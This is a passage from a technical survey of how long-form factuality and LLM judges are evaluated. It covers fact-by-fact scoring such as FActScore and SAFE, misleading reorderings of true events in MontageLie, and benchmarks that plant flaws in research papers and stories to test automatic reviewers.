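SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the method beyond biographies. According to *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), SAFE rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, discards facts that are irrelevant to the question, runs five Google searches per fact by default, and has a model give a verdict. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access check 786 facts from biographies. FActScore's verdicts matched the majority's 70% of the time, and SAFE's matched 84% of the time. Zhao and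 colleagues' own cheaper method, which tries Wikipedia first and Google second, reached 89%. FActScore did worst mainly because it checked each biography against a single Wikipedia page, which leaves out many true facts. SAFE's extra searching took 28 minutes per response. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) also cites the objection that SAFE's relevance filter removes claims that a checker ought to verify.

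Precision alone favors short, cautious answers, so Wei and colleagues added a target number of facts, K. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, give the formulas. If S is the number of supported facts and P is precision, then

R = S/K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

An answer with 48 supported facts out of 50 has a precision of 0.96. If K is 64, recall (R) is 48/64, or 0.75, and F1@64 is 0.84. Including recall can change which model ranks higher. *HalluLens* (2025) quotes figures in which Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5 on F1@64, against 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

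### Why the order of the facts makes no difference

Give each fact a value of 1 if the source supports it and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

and a sum is the same whatever order its terms come in. Reordering the facts therefore cannot change the score. Nor can it change F1@K, which uses the same two counts. No improvement to the fact-checking model would help, because a perfect checker would give each fact the same verdict wherever it appeared.

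Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, use three events to show how true statements can mislead when reordered. In the first version, Mike hit Amy, they broke up, and Amy then went to the movies with John. The second version puts the movies first, then the blow, then the breakup. Its readers will probably conclude that Mike hit Amy because she went out with John. All three facts are true in both versions, so both get a factuality score of 100%.

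Readers routinely draw such conclusions. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example of a sentence stating that John fought with Marilyn and decided to leave her. Most people infer that the fight came first, and often that it led to the decision. Linguists call this inference conjunction buttressing. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence would be literally true but misleading.

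Reordering sometimes changes the list of atomic facts, although the argument assumes it doesn't. If the second version read "Mike hit Amy after she went to the movies with John", the order would be part of a statement, and a checker could mark that statement false. Moving a sentence can also change whom "he" refers to. Decomposition misses order that a text only implies, and good narrative prose leaves most of its order implicit.

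Internal contradictions are less clear-cut. The hospital's scanner report gave the machine's use as 62% on page two and 94% on page eight. If the hospital's records say 94%, the checker marks the figure on page two as unsupported, so decomposition finds the problem. But ChatGPT's biographies had about 22 facts per hundred words. At that density, a 3,000-word report contains some 670 facts, and one wrong fact lowers the score by 0.15 percentage points, as much as a misspelled name would. If the checker searches the open web, it may also find one page that supports each figure and pass both. Min and colleagues avoid that problem by assuming that the source doesn't contradict itself.

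They also assume that every fact has equal weight. They illustrate the limits of this assumption with a short biography of Mary I of England. Nearly all its facts are correct, but it describes her removal from the line of succession and omits how she returned to it and became queen.

### True facts about two different people

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found that language models can combine true facts into a false biography without anyone intending to deceive. They collected 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. They gave language models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. Llama 2 13B wrote about a Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure. The paragraph describes a man who never existed, but its FActScore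 is 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact.

Their corrected measure, D-FActScore, first groups the facts according to whom a reader with no outside knowledge would think they describe. It then matches each group to one Wikipedia page and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both measures to 100 paragraphs from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore, by people | D-FActScore, by people | D-FActScore, automatic |
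|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept each fact accurate, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart. The automatic version, which used GPT-3.5, ranked the models correctly but was too lenient. It found a 9-point gap between Llama's two scores, while human evaluators found a 16-point gap.

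D-FActScore restores only the links between facts that share a subject. In a biography of one person, all the facts fall into one group, so their order again doesn't affect the score. Chiang and Lee acknowledge that their method doesn't cover false causal claims. Their example is the claim that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, which joins two true facts.

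### MontageLie: false stories made of true events

Zheng and colleagues built a benchmark, MontageLie, to measure how often evaluators miss a misleading order. They started with 1,303 summaries, 666 of television episodes and 637 of literary texts, each paired with the transcript or text it summarizes. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, turned each summary into four lies:

1. It split the summary into a chronological list of events.
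2. A program shuffled the list by a controlled amount.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote the story again one event at a time. At each step the prompt told it that the new event happened after everything so far. Given the whole shuffled list at once, the model often failed to keep the order.

The amount of shuffling depends on inversions, which are pairs of events whose order is reversed. With n events there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so

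shuffle degree = inversions / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five events make 10 pairs. In the order 4 2 5 1 3, event 4 wrongly comes before events 1, 2 and 3, event 2 before event 1, and event 5 before events 1 and 3. Six of the 10 pairs are therefore inverted, which gives a shuffle degree of 0.6. The table gives one five-event example for each of the benchmark's four levels.

| Level | Permitted shuffle degree | Example order | Inversions | Shuffle degree |
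|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.80–0.90 | 5 4 2 3 1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Medium | 0.55–0.65 | 4 2 5 1 3 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 0.30–0.40 | 3 1 4 2 5 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Extreme | 0.05–0.15 | 2 1 3 4 5 | 1 | 0.1 |

"Easy" means easy to detect, since those stories present events in nearly reverse order. Shuffle degree is a rescaled Kendall's tau (tau = 1 − 2 × shuffle degree), so the extreme example has a tau of 0.8 with the true order. The measure counts every reversed pair equally, even though swapping a blow and a date changes who is to blame and swapping two unrelated events may do no harm.

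MontageLie also has a good control for harmless reordering. GPT-4o-mini rephrased every true summary and every lie using a different narrative technique, such as flashback, while keeping the meaning. An honest flashback presents events out of order without misleading anyone, so an evaluator that only compared sentence order would wrongly penalize it.

Two annotators checked the texts made from 50 of the summaries. They judged that 96 to 100% of the lies at each level of shuffling, including the lightest, differed in meaning from the true summary. They also judged that 98 to 100% of the lies kept the events intact, that 94 to 98% read smoothly, and that at least 98% of the paraphrases kept the meaning.

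An evaluator receives the full source and one summary and scores how well the two agree. The table gives the AUC for telling true summaries from lies, where 50% is chance.

| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole text, LLM judges** | | | | | |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.80 | 65.80 | 63.13 | 59.24 | 63.49 |
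| Qwen3 14B | 62.22 | 61.88 | 60.63 | 57.95 | 60.67 |
| Qwen3 8B | 64.43 | 60.98 | 57.83 | 54.20 | 59.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.14 | 60.87 | 58.41 | 54.44 | 58.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 60.27 | 58.90 | 57.50 | 54.93 | 57.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.53 | 56.52 | 55.22 | 53.60 | 55.47 |
| **Whole text, word overlap** | | | | | |
| ROUGE-1 | 53.92 | 54.06 | 53.77 | 54.11 | 53.96 |
| **Sentence by sentence** | | | | | |
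| AlignScore | 56.51 | 56.89 | 56.82 | 56.30 | 56.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 56.54 | 56.02 | 55.17 | 55.68 | 55.85 |
| SummaC-ZS | 51.13 | 51.69 | 51.96 | 51.70 | 51.62 |
| **Fact by fact** | | | | | |
| FActScore (GPT-4o-mini) | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |

FActScore performs at chance, as expected from how it is calculated. The same model does nearly 14 points better when asked about the whole text. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters also score at about chance.

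ROUGE-1 scores about 54%, even though it only counts the words that a summary shares with its source and ignores their order. People wrote the original summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote the lies, so slight differences in wording probably account for the 4 points above chance. Such differences may also explain some of the sentence-level methods' small lead over chance, because their scores hardly change between the easy and extreme levels. The better LLM judges' scores do change. GPT-4o-mini, for example, falls from 69% to 59% as the false order approaches the true one, as expected of a judge that responds weakly to order.

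An average of 64% doesn't show whether a judge often prefers the lie or often gives it the same rating as the true summary. A tie counts as half, so a judge that tied the two summaries two thirds of the time and was nearly always right about the rest would score about 65%. That judge would need a finer scale or a direct comparison, whereas one that often preferred the lie would need better comprehension.

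The result also comes from short summaries, which averaged 259 words and never reached 1,000, though the sources averaged about 4,200. All the judges were small models or dated from 2024. The study has no human score for comparison, because the annotators compared each lie with a correct summary, which is much easier than working out the order of events from a long transcript.

### Evidence from stronger models

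Newer models would probably do better on MontageLie, but the evidence is indirect. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sort events into chronological order. Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, improved the sorting substantially. However, the events were already in the models' training data, so the models did not have to reconstruct a timeline from an unfamiliar text. The Qwen3.5-27B judges in the damage tests lowered their ratings when cause and effect were swapped, but those passages were at most 400 words long.

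A capable judge may also check a text fact by fact without being told to. *FACTWASH* (2026) tested judges on short notes for an AI system's memory, some of which had turned hearsay into plain fact. The judge had to decide whether a note would mislead someone who read it later. On notes from a real extraction system, it missed 14 of the 20 that a human labeller had flagged. Its explanations for the misses included the remark that the note "accurately captures the core fact". The judge had checked that the claim survived but overlooked the missing "might" or "reportedly". Replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Sonnet 5 reduced the problem but did not remove it. These notes are short and their fault is not the order of their statements, but the same mistake is built into FActScore, which checks facts one at a time.

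### Scores that include order

Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore as a remedy, which divides a text into events and descriptive facts, such as a character's job. It checks each fact and event against the source, checks whether the events are in the right order, and combines the results into a weighted precision score.

Suppose a simplified version of the score gives half its weight to the share of true facts and half to the share of event pairs in the right order. All three facts in the misleading story about Amy are true, but only one of its three event pairs, the blow before the breakup, is in the right order. It scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3, or 67%, while the true story scores 100%.

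The paper claims that DoveScore beats earlier fine-grained methods by more than 8%. The best of those, AlignScore, reached 56.63%, so a gain of just over 8 points puts DoveScore at about 65%. GPT-4o-mini reached 64.23% with one question about the whole text. DoveScore's extra steps therefore add very little for a developer who only needs to know whether a summary misleads. Unlike a single rating, though, DoveScore can identify the fact or sequence that failed.

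Chan and colleagues suggest checking what readers would infer as well as what the text states. In their method, claim expansion, a language model lists the conclusions that people would probably draw from a claim, and the checker tests those too. For the story about Amy, the list might include "Mike hit Amy because she went out with John", which the source doesn't support. This addresses the cause of the problem more directly than counting event pairs does, and it could cover false causes, as in the Mount Fuji example. But their position paper includes no experiment, and the model might list inferences that no reader would make.

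Another option is to write the required order into a rubric. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) argue that a flat list of facts cannot express an ordered process, such as how an object developed into its modern form. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has a check for each required step and another for the sequence. Each check scores 1 if met, 0.5 if partly met, 0 if missing and −2 if contradicted. Within each level of importance, the total is divided by the number of checks, with contradicted checks counted twice. An answer that names all four steps of a process in the wrong order meets four checks. If the judge marks the sequence as contradicted, the answer scores (4 − 2)/(4 + 2), or 0.33, instead of 1. This works only if someone knew in advance which order mattered. GAMUT has 1,813 questions, and human annotators verified the rubric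 for each one.

### Restoring the context of single facts

Decomposition can also remove the context a checker needs to understand a fact. Zhao and colleagues give the example "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which a checker can't verify without knowing which film is meant. Adding the missing context back is called decontextualization. SAFE does this in a separate step, while VeriScore, another 2024 method, uses neighboring sentences when it extracts the claims.

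How much context to add to a fact is a matter of judgment. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) proposes two competing criteria: a fact should be able to stand alone, and it should carry as little added information as possible. A checker given too little context may verify a fact about the wrong person, while too much context can cause a mostly correct claim to be rejected over one wrong detail.

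TriQua (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) is a method designed to ease that trade-off. One example in the paper is the claim that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. TriQua stores the core claim as a triple (France, has population of, 64.5 million) and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. Each part counts as one unit, so if only the year is wrong, the claim scores 2 out of 3. It would score zero under a method that treated the whole sentence as a single claim.

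Qualifiers can also express cause and sequence, so TriQua could record that one event followed another, but only if the extracting model finds that relation in the text. For long texts, the tests used chunks of about 300 characters, with the preceding chunk as context, so an order that emerges over several pages would be hard to capture. Capturing such an order couldn't have improved TriQua's result in the main test, because the human scores used for comparison were the share of supported atomic facts. TriQua's scores had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.91 with those human scores on 157 ChatGPT biographies.

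FactReasoner, by Marinescu and colleagues, instead connects pieces of evidence. It starts each atomic fact at a 50% probability of being true and each retrieved passage at 99%. A model then estimates which passages support or contradict the fact and which contradict one another. In their example, one passage supports a fact with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The weights are roughly 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for "true" and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for "false". With a small allowance for errors in the passages, the fact has a 32% probability of being true. If a third passage contradicts the second, the probability rises to 59%.

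This drops Min and colleagues' assumption that sources never conflict, which matters when checking facts against the web. But the graph has no direct links between the facts in the answer. The final score is the number of facts that are more likely true than false, so reordering them doesn't change it.

### The case for decomposition

Min and colleagues did not present FActScore as a measure of overall quality. They say it leaves out qualities such as coherence and consistency, and they warn that it may not suit writing with implicit deception. MontageLie shows how a precision score can fail when people use it for a purpose its designers excluded.

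Decomposition suits its intended purpose because it checks every detail, including those that a judge reading a long text might miss, and identifies the ones that fail. This allowed Min and colleagues to find that errors become more common towards the end of a biography. Zhao and colleagues found that the precision of GPT-4o's biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. A single rating from 1 to 5 would hardly change in response to a fall of that size, and it would not show a developer which statements to correct. Chen and colleagues also argue that judges are more consistent on narrow pass-or-fail checks than when weighing coverage, importance and order at once.

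However, finding errors one at a time does not always produce a better verdict. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also tested short, complex claims that came with the evidence needed to check them. Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from 2026, scored 86.2 on F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) when it checked each claim whole, and 85.9 with TriQua. The gap was wider for the smaller Qwen3.5-122B, which scored 87.6 when it checked claims whole and 83.5 with TriQua. Decomposition was too strict in these tests because one rejected part was enough to reject a claim that was right as a whole.

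## Flaws planted in research papers and stories

Researchers have planted flaws in research papers and stories to test whether LLM judges notice them. For example, a paper may report every measurement correctly but claim more than the measurements support, or a story may contradict its first page in a sentence that reads well on its own. In 2025, automatic reviewers barely reacted to broken arguments in papers, while the best models matched people at finding plot holes in short stories. The reviewers had to write a general review, whereas the story judges had to say whether the text had a flaw. Later experiments show that this difference explains only part of the gap.

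### Breaking the argument of a paper

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, describe a paper's reasoning as four levels. A method produces results, results support conclusions, and conclusions support findings, which are the contributions the paper claims. A finding is sound only if every conclusion beneath it is sound and the conclusions together are enough to support it. Conclusions depend on results in the same way. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reader can check the other links from the paper alone.

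Dycke and Gurevych took 133 accepted papers from AI and language-technology conferences held between 2023 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini extracted the reasoning of each paper, broke one link, and edited the passages affected. It made three kinds of damaging edit:

- Finding: the claim outgrows its conclusions. The model turns a correlation into a cause, reverses cause and effect, or drops a condition. One paper had claimed that its speech model beat text-only systems and earlier speech models. The edited version claimed that it beat "all existing models".
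- Conclusion: the paper draws on a result that its experiments never produced. A 5% gain in accuracy on mathematics problems acquired "an even greater improvement of 7%".
- Result: a measurement changes while the conclusion that rests on it stays. In one table, a consistency score for ChatGPT went from 0.907 to 0.807.

Four types of neutral edit served as controls: switching sentences between active and passive voice, changing American spelling to British, adding small language errors, and rearranging the layout. There were 391 damaged copies and 540 neutral ones. The neutral edits changed slightly more text on average, so the amount of editing could not explain a stronger reaction to the damaged copies.

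Three language researchers checked a sample of 92 damaged copies. They judged that 90% of the edits harmed the paper's soundness and that 79% changed no more than necessary. But they often disagreed about the harm, partly because some edits did little more than insert a word such as "significant". The researchers saw the edits highlighted, so their verdicts don't show how often an expert reading the paper normally would notice the flaw.

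### Reviews that hardly changed

Dycke and Gurevych tested LLM judges that write a full review, usually with a rating. They compared the review of each edited copy with the review of the original. If the judge had detected the flaw, the edited copy's review should have had more comments about the research logic, a smaller share of positive statements, and a lower rating.

All 12 reviewers tested were built on models from 2025 or earlier. Nine consisted of a general model with a reviewing prompt. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, Phi-4 and two DeepSeek models, and most were tested both with and without the conference's guidelines. The other three were TreeReviewer, which divides a review into a tree of questions, and Reviewer2 and DeepReviewer, which had extra training on peer reviews.

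No reviewer reacted significantly more to the damaging edits than to the neutral ones on any of the three measures. For most reviewers, the average effect of neutral edits was close to zero, and the average effect of damaging edits was similar. Dycke and Gurevych express the gap between the two as

z = |average effect of damage − average effect of neutral edits| / standard deviation of the neutral effects

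and average it over the three measures. The highest value was 0.126, for Reviewer2. GPT-4.1 had 0.078, GPT-4o-mini had 0.063 without guidelines and 0.053 with them, and DeepSeek V3 had 0.018 without guidelines. If the effects follow a bell curve, a z of 0.126 means that a damaged copy would get a harsher review than a neutral copy about 54% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. Even that is generous, because the formula ignores the direction of the gap.

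The measures themselves worked when Dycke and Gurevych tested them on a simulated ideal reviewer. They created it by paraphrasing GPT-4o-mini's real reviews, adding a comment on each planted flaw and lowering the rating. It had a z of 1.702, or about 89% on the same conversion.

Part of the problem was that the reviews were unstable. For most of the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych compared the review of an original paper with the review of a neutral copy, and measured the points found in both as a percentage of all the points in either. This overlap ranged from 27% for DeepReviewer to 57% for GPT-4o-mini. Changing the spelling or layout could therefore replace half of a reviewer's points, and so much variation makes a reaction to one broken argument hard to detect.

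### What an average effect can hide

Reviewers could catch some of the flaws and still leave the average change in rating close to zero. Suppose a reviewer catches one flaw in ten and takes off one point each time, which lowers the average rating by 0.1. If ratings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 0.8, comparing 391 damaged copies with 540 neutral ones gives a standard error of about 0.05. The drop would narrowly miss statistical significance, even though one author in ten had received a valid criticism. The result does rule out a reviewer that caught half the flaws and marked them down, because that drop would be easy to detect.

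*ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026) counted individual detections on 115 papers from the same dataset. A reviewer succeeded if its list of weaknesses mentioned the planted flaw. Three systems that prompted the large Qwen3.5-397B model succeeded on 15 to 21% of the papers, and two small models trained on human reviews succeeded on 2% and 5%. The large model had the most trouble with inflated findings, catching 9 or 10% of them, compared with 20 to 27% of the unsupported conclusions.

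ProReviewer itself did best, at 27%, although it runs on a model with only 8 billion parameters. It reads a paper one section at a time and keeps a log of the claims it finds, marking each as supported, weak, invalid or still to be verified. At every step it uses the log to decide what to read next. It sometimes recorded a flaw in its log but left it out of the review, so a review that doesn't mention a flaw is weak evidence that the model failed to notice it.

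### Making a plot hole

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a similar test from public-domain fairy tales, legends and other short stories. They planted continuity errors, in which a story contradicts something it has already established:

1. GPT-4o divides a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes. It keeps those of moderate importance to the plot.
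2. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story as if one of those facts were false.
3. A program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. GPT-4o looks at the changed lines and decides whether they contradict the rest. The story survives if the answer is yes in at least four attempts out of five.
5. At least three people read the story and the alleged error, and the majority decides whether the error is real.

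One story introduces Eckert, an old recluse in Vermont who never speaks of his own affairs. When he disappears, his neighbours' theories are "colored by the personal stories Eckert had shared over the years". This contradicts the opening, but a reader who has forgotten the opening would see nothing wrong with the sentence.

People accepted about 70% of the edited stories they saw, which left 207. These and 207 unaltered stories make up the FlawedFictions benchmark, and the stories average 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales, 97 of them flawed. They run from 1,200 to 4,000 words and average 2,703, close to the length of the hospital's scanner report.

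The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, the judge says whether the story contains a continuity error. In localization, it must also quote the lines that contain the error and the earlier lines they contradict. At least one sentence in each group must be correct. A judge gets full marks for correctly finding no error in an intact story, so one that always answers "no error" scores about 50% on both tasks.

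Comparing sentences two at a time does not solve either task. Ahuja and colleagues ran a program that checked every pair of sentences in a story for contradiction. It scored 53% on detection and 4% on localization, because many sentences that seem to conflict in isolation are consistent within the story.

### Scores fall on longer stories

The table gives percentages for selected judges. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The human scores come from nine undergraduates studying English, who together gave three answers for each of 50 short stories. The verifier is a second call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet that checks each proposed error.

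| Judge | Detection, short | Localization, short | Detection, long | Localization, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76 | 68 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with verifier | 74 | 68 | 60 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 73 | 66 | 54 | 37 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 62 | 53 | 56 | 42 |
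| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 38 | 53 | 16 |
| Always "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the students on short stories, but on long ones even the best judge scored barely higher than always answering "no error" would. More reasoning did not reliably help. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high on the short stories changed o1's localization score from 65% to 64% and o3-mini's from 52% to 47%.

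The judges failed on long stories in different ways. OpenAI's o1 flagged only 29% of the flawed stories and, by calculation from its published scores, about 9% of the intact ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 81% of the flawed stories but also about 71% of the intact ones. It quoted the right lines in 46% of the flawed stories, compared with 12% for o1. An editor willing to check every flagged story might prefer Claude, but a developer who used it to filter out inconsistent stories automatically would lose most of the intact ones.

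Some of the errors that judges reported in unaltered stories were real. People reviewed 37 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reported and agreed with 8, and Ahuja and colleagues removed stories with such errors from the scoring. Other reports came from misreading the story. A judge might treat a character's bluff as a contradiction, lose count of who was still alive, or object to magic in a fairy tale. The students rarely made these mistakes and usually erred by overlooking a detail.

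Length may not explain the whole drop, because the long set contains only fairy tales and has no human score for comparison. Within the short set, though, the localization score also fell as stories got longer for all 14 judges that Ahuja and colleagues analysed. The trend was statistically significant for 13 of them, but weak (correlations of about −0.1 to −0.2).

### Plot holes in stories that models write

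Ahuja and colleagues then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the verifier to look for continuity errors in text by other models. It flagged 31% of a set of original fairy tales and at least 45% of each model's summaries of them, with GPT-4o's summaries having the lowest rate. In a second test, models retold classic stories in a modern setting. The detector flagged 14% of the originals, 27% of the retellings by Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini.

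These rates count unconfirmed alarms. In the benchmark, the same detector flagged about 15% of the intact short stories and 30% of the intact long ones, so false alarms could account for nearly all the alarms on the originals. The increases are more informative, and the examples show where they come from. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep and he chases a prince. Each statement in a summary by Claude 3.5 Haiku was true to the source, but the summary omitted the waking, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while asleep.

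*Lost in Stories* (2026) also uses an LLM judge to find and classify consistency errors in long generated stories. The false alarms on long fairy tales show that such a judge needs testing on consistent stories of the same length before its error counts can be trusted.

### Asking for a review or asking for a flaw

The two 2025 experiments gave their judges very different instructions. Dycke and Gurevych prompted theirs to write a "rigorous, objective, and constructive review" that filled in a conference's template. A prompt for the story task, reproduced in *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), contains a definition of a continuity error followed by the question "Is there a continuity error in the provided story?" A judge has to take a position on consistency to answer that question, but a reviewer can fill in the template without doing so, by commenting on novelty,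 clarity and missing experiments.

The experiments also differ in their models, the length and subject of the texts, and what they measure. Dycke and Gurevych's comparison subtracts complaints a reviewer would also make about the original, so indiscriminate criticism doesn't count. A judge that flagged 81% of flawed stories and 71% of sound ones would show only a small effect on that measure too.

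GPT-4o-mini, which appears in both experiments, barely reacted to broken arguments when it reviewed papers. It also scored close to guessing when asked outright about plot holes in short stories, with 48%, or 53% with a step-by-step prompt. These results suggest that the lack of a direct question was not the main obstacle in the paper reviews. Stronger models succeeded on the short stories, but Dycke and Gurevych tested none of the best-performing ones on papers.

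A cleaner test gives the same model both instructions for the same text. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to a 2026 machine-learning conference. For one error, Alharbi changed a statement that the researchers trained on "distinct splits with no overlap" to say that they trained and tested on the same data, but left the section on the experimental setup describing separate data. The evidence against each error stayed in the paper, so a reviewer could in principle find all of them.

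Two open models, Pixtral Large from November 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL 72B from early 2025, wrote the reviews. They found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt, and only 22.2% even when the prompt also told them to cross-check the paper. The added instruction named some of the comparisons to make, such as numbers in the abstract against those in the tables, so it gave more help than simply asking the models to look for flaws. Alharbi used the cross-checking prompt only on papers with planted errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompt also produced more false alarms.

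### The same comparison with 2026 models

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, ran a similar comparison with stronger models. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers of up to 20 pages, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They used two prompts, a one-sentence request for a referee report and 978 lines of detailed instructions for checking the argument, mathematics, numbers and citations.

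Many of the errors were local, such as a wrong sign in an equation. The category closest to global structure is "general issues". It includes contradictions between the abstract and the body and between methods and results, but also typing errors. The table gives the percentage of errors found with the short prompt, followed by the percentage found with the long one.

| Model | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, general issues | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, general issues |
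|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 → 61.3 | 66.7 → 72.7 | 63.9 → 81.1 | 68.9 → 84.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 → 53.3 | 48.8 → 58.1 | 43.9 → 72.2 | 66.7 → 68.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 → 37.3 | 26.7 → 35.6 | 11.1 → 51.1 | 28.9 → 57.8 |

GPT-5.5 found about two thirds of the general issues when Zubeldia and colleagues asked it only for a referee report, so a strong model can report inconsistencies without being told to look for them. The long prompt helped weaker models most, and much of its benefit came from better checks of mathematics, numbers and citations. Its effect on general issues is less certain, because the figures for them each have a margin of error of roughly 7 to 18 points.

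The choice of model mattered at least as much as the prompt. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the reviewers on clean copies of the papers. In astrophysics, the long prompt lowered the share of GPT-5.5's criticisms that were clearly false from 8.7% to 3.4%, but in machine learning it raised that share for all three models, to between 11.5% and 22.7%.

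Even when every prompt asks for problems, how a system reads the paper affects how many errors it detects. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. Their baseline asked a model to read the whole paper in one pass and list every issue. OpenAIReview, an open-source system, checks one passage at a time against its neighbours and a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far. It raised detection from 59.8% to 71.6% with GPT-5.5 and from 54.3% to 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.7.

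The gain was largest for errors in prose. Detection of faulty reasoning rose from 36.8% to 68.4%, while detection of simple changes to equations rose less. This fits the purpose of the running summary, which lets the model compare a passage with a claim made many pages earlier. Dividing up the paper does not help by itself. A system called "coarse", which gives each section to a separate agent and then filters the comments, found only 12 to 21% of the errors with four cheaper models. The same models found 15 to 31% in a single pass.

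*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote a review for each of 22,977 papers submitted to the AAAI-26 conference. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluation, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticized and revised its own draft. On papers with planted weaknesses, it substantially outperformed a simple LLM review. But 49.4% of the reviewers and organizers who answered a survey said that the AI review had missed points a human would probably have caught, while 14% disagreed.

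### Missing evidence, and ratings that stay the same

The hardest flaws to detect may be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers by changing or deleting text. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 with extended thinking caught 52, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. All the systems together caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of preregistration (a public record of the plan made before the study) and the statement that the paper reported every measure. No sentence in the paper is wrong as a result, but without these details a reader can't rule out that the researchers selected favourable results.

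GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to find 71 errors. Litvak did not check how many of the other comments were valid, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model separates serious flaws from minor or imaginary ones.

The experiments by Zubeldia, Nguyen and Litvak count the errors that a review mentions but don't measure whether its rating falls, and a developer may use only the rating. In Alharbi's experiment, human reviewers gave clearly rejected papers an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clearly accepted ones 6.8. The two models, given only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. A current model may do better, but listing more correct criticisms would not show that its rating reflects them.

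## How a long response becomes one score

If a judge gives a text the same rating after an editor damages it, the judge may have missed the damage, or detected it without lowering the rating. Telling these apart requires knowing how the judge turns several thousand words into one number. A sequence classifier computes the number from its internal state at the last token. An LLM judge computes it from its internal state just before it writes the rating, which may come after several paragraphs of its own reasoning.

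### The state at the last token

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its internal state, and revises that list in a series of layers. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, has 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per state. In each layer, attention compares the current token with the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and mixes information from them into the current state. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a token's state can use earlier tokens but not later ones. Only the last token's state can therefore draw on the whole text, which is why reward models take their score from it. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model that reads several responses in one pass but still scores each one from the state of that response's last token.

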